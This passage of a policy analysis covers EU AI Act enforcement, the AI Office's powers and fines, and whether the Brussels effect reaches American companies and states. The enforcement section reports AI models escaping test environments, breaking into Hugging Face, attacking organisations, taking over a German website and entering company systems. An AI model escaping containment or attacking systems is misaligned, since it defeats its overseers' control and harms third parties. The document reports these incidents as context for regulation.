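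Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had some grounds for the second claim, since the Act does not list the four named risks or set deadlines in days. But companies that don't sign "are still bound by the AI Act's obligations" (Chatham House, 2025) and may show in some other way that they comply.

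### What the AI Office can do

Lawfare returned to the subject in May 2026, less than three months before the enforcement powers began. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out three powers that the AI Office can use in turn. Christoph is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who works on AI oversight.

Under Article 91 the office can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The provider must then give access, which can include source code. Under Article 93 the office can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it from the EU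 market.

Before using the second or third power, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers during that dialogue to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can promise to change its conduct and so end an investigation without a formal finding against it.

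Fines back up all three powers. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of 300 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 9 billion euros. Below a turnover of 500 million euros, the maximum is 15 million euros, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a provider with a turnover of 200 million euros, it is 7.5 percent. The Commission must keep any actual fine proportionate.

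Christoph notes that the maximum fine is lower than under the EU's data protection law (4 percent) or the Digital Services Act (6 percent), but considers direct enforcement by the Commission an advantage. National authorities enforce the data protection law, and some have been slow or short of money. The Commission also supervises and fines the largest online platforms itself under the Digital Services Act, so the advantage is only over the data protection law.

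That similarity makes the Digital Services Act a good precedent. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that the early cases persuaded platforms to take the law seriously. The Commission issued the first fine, 120 million euros against X, in December 2025, two years after the case began. At a similar pace, the first fine for a general-purpose model would come in 2028.

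The AI Office also starts with fewer people than the team behind the Digital Services Act, which could draw on years of experience with competition cases. The unit for models with systemic risk is small, and few outside experts can evaluate such models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The evaluation unit had 36 when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), though the two numbers may not count quite the same jobs. Christoph expected the Digital Omnibus to add to the office's workload by giving it sole supervision of many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

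### Enforcement since August 2026

Christoph thought the office's first move would show what kind of regulator it meant to be. It could establish a routine by sending requests to everyone who had signed the Code, or it could wait for something to go wrong. The office sent the requests, but things were already going wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

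The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, a Commission spokesman told MLex, a regulatory news service. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55.

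The requests also bear on whether signing the Code matters. Christoph had noted that the Commission promised to trust signatories more and to question other companies more closely. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If so, Meta has gained little by refusing to sign, because the office will judge it by much the same standards. Mätzler has seen the office's approach first-hand while representing model providers before it, but also has a financial interest in companies' concerns about it.

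The requests came under Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. In September 2024, after her predecessor Thierry Breton resigned, Benizri said on a Lawfare podcast that Virkkunen had called for less regulation and did not appear to share Breton's willingness to intervene (Frazier, Benizri and Patja (2024), in *Itsiq Benizri on the Regulatory and Political Implications of Thierry Breton’s Resignation*). Benizri was right about new legislation, given the omnibus, but Virkkunen has moved about as fast on enforcement as Breton did with the platforms.

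More incidents followed in September. The Commission received a report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of "many losses of control recently" (AFP, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). Regnier later reminded journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Google then disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

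So far the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers on OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

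Any case will have to deal with Article 2(8), which Christoph's article does not discuss. This provision exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market. Both companies' summer incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

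The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's sources for a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is strongest if the escaped models were versions of ones already on sale in the EU. If they were new, unreleased models, the exemption could defeat the case, which would leave the AI Office with no power over a dangerous model until it went on the market.

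## Whether Brussels or Washington would set the rules for American companies

Lawfare's contributors sometimes conflated three things: the EU applying its law to American companies that sell in Europe, those companies following the same rules in the United States, and American lawmakers writing similar rules. The AI Office is doing the first when it questions OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Reach, adoption and copying

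Suppose a company in Chicago sells hiring software to an employer in Paris. Under the Act's extraterritorial reach, the company has to meet the Act's requirements for that sale. If it then sells the same version everywhere because one version is cheaper to build than two, it has adopted the EU's rules worldwide. A government could also copy the rules, as Illinois would if it passed a law with the same requirements.

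Gaumond defined the Brussels effect in 2021 as the EU's attempt to apply its rules to foreign companies "through extraterritoriality means". That definition covers the legal reach of EU rules, but Bradford's theory is about companies adopting those rules and other governments copying them. Bradford has explained that companies can be expected to obey the rules of a market they want to sell in, and that the Brussels effect occurs when they extend those rules to the rest of their business. Gaumond's closing section did report the theory correctly for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Nearly 120 countries had passed privacy laws inspired by the EU's, and companies such as Google, Netflix and Uber had adopted a single global privacy policy.

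The EU needs only a statute and someone to enforce it to apply its rules to American companies, but whether those companies adopt the rules worldwide depends on costs. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford lists five conditions for such adoption: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is expensive to split into regional versions. It is doubtful that AI meets the last condition.

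Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written before the text was final, applied this test to particular products. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, so a separate European version would be hard to build. A developer that makes a different hiring model for each client can follow the Act for European clients and skip the expensive parts for everyone else. A notice that a chatbot is a machine costs almost nothing, so most websites would probably show it everywhere. Brookings also expected other countries to copy the EU rules once companies had adopted them, because those companies would then lobby against conflicting laws elsewhere.

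### Cooperation with Brussels

MacCarthy and Propp predicted in April 2021 that the United States would not copy the Act's general rules or its pre-sale checks. They expected the Biden administration to leave AI to individual agencies, as Obama and Trump had. But they suggested that the two governments could still spare companies some duplicate work. American companies might, under US government supervision, certify themselves as meeting EU criteria, or each side might accept the other's conformity assessments. Agencies that regulate finance, consumer protection or employment could compare their AI rules with those of their European counterparts and perhaps recognise some of those rules.

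This plan was attractive because neither side had to give up its philosophy of regulation. But it based self-certification on Privacy Shield, which was a poor model. That scheme for transferring personal data to the United States had lasted four years when the EU's highest court struck it down in July 2020. Mutual recognition has better prospects on paper, since Article 39 of the final Act lets foreign bodies carry out the outside checks if their country has an agreement with the EU. This would mainly help makers of products such as medical devices, because providers of most listed systems assess themselves.

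Gaumond wanted Washington to go further and help shape the text. American companies would have to comply with it anyway, the EU had invited the incoming Biden administration to work jointly on AI, and at least two years of drafting remained. There was also common ground, since a 2019 bill in Congress and a Canadian government directive had already used levels of risk.

The EU and the United States could try to coordinate through the Trade and Technology Council, which they set up in June 2021. Benizri and colleagues reported two years later that it had expert groups on terminology and risk measurement and was preparing a voluntary code of conduct. Its last meeting before Trump returned to office was in April 2024. The final Act uses the definition of AI from the OECD, to which the United States belongs, but the structure of the law remained European. Brookings pointed out that American companies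 can also influence the rules through international standards bodies, where they have a voice and which work closely with the European ones. Most of the AI standards are unfinished, so companies can still do this.

### The forecast that Washington would lead

Raul and Mushka argued in February 2024 that the United States would lead on AI rules, as it had on cybersecurity, instead of leaving them to Europe, as it had with privacy. Their main evidence was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The White House had announced that agencies had met all of its 90-day deadlines. Nine agencies had assessed the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, and developers of the most powerful systems already had to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, while the AI Act was not yet law. The order also had some legal force because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a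 1950 law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry.

The order came before the EU's rules, but it applied to fewer companies and required less of them. Its reporting duty began at 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU's threshold for systemic-risk duties is 10^25. The provider of a general-purpose model between 10^25 and 10^26, such as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at 3.8 × 10^25, has systemic-risk duties in the EU, including reducing the risks it finds, but did not have to report the training run under the order. Above 10^26, the order made developers disclose their test results and security measures, but it did not make them reduce risks.

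A president can also cancel an executive order in a day. Raul and Mushka mentioned an industry campaign against the order, the possibility of a new president and the doubtful prospects of a bill in Congress, but they did not change their forecast in response. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, as Mok recounts in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* The Act's first bans began to apply thirteen days later. The revocation removed the main American alternative, so no comparable American law was in force when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August. The revocation is not evidence that anyone adopted or copied the EU's rules.

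One part of Biden's programme, guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI, lasted longer. Raul and Mushka described a draft that required impact assessments and notices to affected people for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" uses, and suggested that it perhaps emulated the AI Act. Their case for American leadership therefore includes one of the better examples of the US possibly copying the EU. The Trump administration rewrote the guidance in April 2025 but kept testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. The guidance binds agencies, not companies that sell to the public.

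Washington may yet create a regulator for AI companies. In the August 2026 Lawfare podcast *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*, Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed a plan reportedly under White House review. The plan is modeled on FINRA, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision.

### Whether companies apply EU rules everywhere

Benizri and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that the Act's extraterritorial reach might lead American companies to look to it "by default". Reach alone would not make the Act their default, since a company can obey it in Europe and ignore it at home. The better argument is that a company with no general federal law to follow still needs a framework for managing risk, and the EU's covers most of what another regulator might ask for. This is plausible for documents and internal procedures, which are easy to reuse.

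Bradford's argument rests on costs. The September 2025 podcast by Bradford and colleagues opened with how the EU uses the Brussels effect to shape AI, and linked to Bradford's New York Times op-ed, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (2025). In the op-ed, Bradford argues that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft saw the Code of Practice as a chance to build trust and streamline their policies around the world. Bradford claims only that the effect "could at least partly hold" for AI.

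Signing the Code is evidence of reach, because these companies have duties in the EU whether or not they sign, as does Meta, which refused. One technical reason to expect adoption as well is that a developer usually trains one model for all its markets. If it leaves pirated books out of the training data, or removes a dangerous ability before release, users in Ohio get the same model as users in Paris. But a developer can easily release a model in some countries and not others. DW's *Europe's AI bosses sound warning on soaring compliance costs* (2024) reported that Apple and Meta had withheld some of their newest AI from Europe. That is evidence against adoption, since the companies changed only what they offered Europeans. Several American developers had also published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so a common worldwide practice need not have come from Brussels.

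Company disclosures mainly suggest that the Act reaches companies outside the EU. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a June 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act were headquartered outside the EU, and more of these were in the United States than in any other country. But an American company may mention the Act simply because it sells in Germany.

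Private contracts extend the Act's reach further. Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that many vendors outside Europe will first encounter the Act in a customer's questionnaire, whatever happens to the official dates. Sharma founded a company in this field and so has a reason to emphasize pressure from customers. Still, a small vendor that has prepared answers for a European customer may well reuse them for American ones.

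### The survey of small firms

Dufault's association complains instead that European rules keep small firms from getting the newest AI tools. Frazier and Dufault discussed its survey in December 2025. TechnoMetrica, a polling company, ran the survey online for the association in two parts, one American and one European. TechnoMetrica's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports answers from 557 owners and senior managers of technology firms with up to 250 employees, collected between 26 August and 7 September 2025. The stated margin of error is 4.4 percentage points. Of the respondents, 123 were in Britain, which is outside the EU.

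Sixty percent reported delayed access to AI tools, though 46 percent called the delays minor and 14 percent significant. Half were actively using AI, compared with 62 percent of the American firms. Among firms that develop AI, 35 percent had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules.

The same respondents were friendlier to regulation than the association is. TechnoMetrica found that 61 percent expected regulation to speed up the adoption of AI by creating clarity and trust, while 16 percent expected it to slow adoption. Fifty-nine percent said additional rules would strengthen innovation, and 15 percent said they would weaken it. ACT | The App Association left both results out of its executive summary. Its press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, also wrongly gives the share who think regulation "at least moderately" affects adoption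 as 76 percent. The correct figure is 52 percent; the higher figure includes the 24 percent who reported only a slight effect.

The cost estimate has a larger error. The association puts the average loss from delays at $109,000 to $375,000 per firm each year, mostly in savings that firms missed because AI tools came late. It multiplied yearly operating expenses of $1.75 million by the length of the delay and by several percentages, such as the 85 percent of firms that save money with AI, but not by the size of the saving, which had a median of 8.9 percent. At that rate a firm saves about $156,000 a year, so a year's delay cannot cost it the $313,000 in savings that the association calculates. Including the missing factor reduces the lost savings to between $7,000 and $28,000, and the total, which also counts lost revenue, to between about $38,000 and $90,000.

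The AI Act also cannot have caused most of the delays. Its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only 24 days when the survey began, and its high-risk duties did not yet apply. In its summary, the association also blames the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. It quotes a member complaining that Apple Intelligence and iPhone Mirroring came late to Europe, delays that Apple itself had blamed on the Digital Markets Act. The Star's *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group* (2022), a Bloomberg report, found that Apple supplied the vast majority of the association's funding.

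Other evidence suggests that small firms have more ordinary problems with the Act. Most Dutch entrepreneurs were still unfamiliar with it in June 2025, according to KVK's *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, which draws on a survey of 651 entrepreneurs. In its *Joint Letter*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance supports the Act's standards but asks the Commission to delay the high-risk duties because the technical standards are late. Where the delays in the association's survey are real, they are a drawback of the reach of EU law. They are also evidence against adoption, because they mean that American companies have a separate release schedule for Europe.

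### American states

Benizri and colleagues had good reason to expect states to imitate the EU. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana had already passed privacy laws that let people opt out of some automated profiling, much as the GDPR does. The article also described a California bill that would have required impact assessments and notices for AI used in decisions about jobs or housing, but the bill failed. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" systems, the closest American equivalent to the Act's high-risk rules, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

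States have gone further with the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover much of the same ground as Article 55 and the Code of Practice:

| | EU (Article 55 and the Code) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Developer's yearly revenue | Any | Above $500 million for the main duties | Above $500 million |
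| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Developer publishes it and must follow it | Developer publishes it and must follow it |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

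The model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls below both state thresholds. A company that has prepared for the Code has done much of the work needed to comply with the state laws, so it has less reason to oppose them, and to that extent Brussels may have made them easier to pass. But the laws are weak evidence that the states copied Brussels, because the 10^26 threshold is the one in Biden's order. California's legislators had already used it in SB 1047, the safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, ten months before the Code came out. Part of the American approach has survived in state law, though Raul and Mushka were wrong about who would keep it going.

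### Copies in other countries

Bradford wrote in the op-ed that South Korea had passed "a version of the A.I. Act", but the country copied more of the EU's vocabulary than its duties. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a much lighter law. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry and need no outside audit. Fines stop at 30 million won (about 21,000 euros), a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum.

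CEPA found few closer copies. Peru has two laws that echo the Act but little capacity to enforce them. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but it belongs to the European Economic Area and takes over most EU market rules, so its adoption is weak evidence of the Act's appeal. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in late 2024, but the lower house had yet to vote on it. Dufault's association, ACT | The App Association, has since taken its survey to Brazil, and *What Europe's Regulatory Experiment and Its Impacts Should Mean for Brazil* (2026) presents Europe's experience as a warning. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland have chosen lighter approaches.

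Other governments have copied the AI Act much less than the GDPR, although the GDPR has had longer to spread. Mok attributes the difference to many governments now wanting AI models and companies of their own, so they see more to lose from strict rules than they did with privacy. CEPA suggests that a serious accident might still lead more governments to copy the Act, because they would want a ready-made law.

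### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has tried to change the Act itself, which would weaken all three of reach, adoption and copying. Velliet (2026), in *Trump II and Digital Governance*, describes a systematic campaign for deregulation in the United States and Europe. Vice President JD Vance called the Act "excessive" in early 2025, and EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute, reported a "barrage of tariff threats" against countries with rules for technology companies. None of the Lawfare articles from 2021 to 2024 discussed whether Washington might respond to the Act with tariffs.

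The EU made no concessions on its digital laws in the trade deal of summer 2025, as Bradford noted, but the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus that November. It is hard to say how much American pressure contributed, because the standards were late anyway and European companies and governments had asked for a delay themselves. The proposal did not satisfy Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who told European officials that relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further digital reforms, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*.

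The final omnibus delayed the high-risk duties but left in place the main duties for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.
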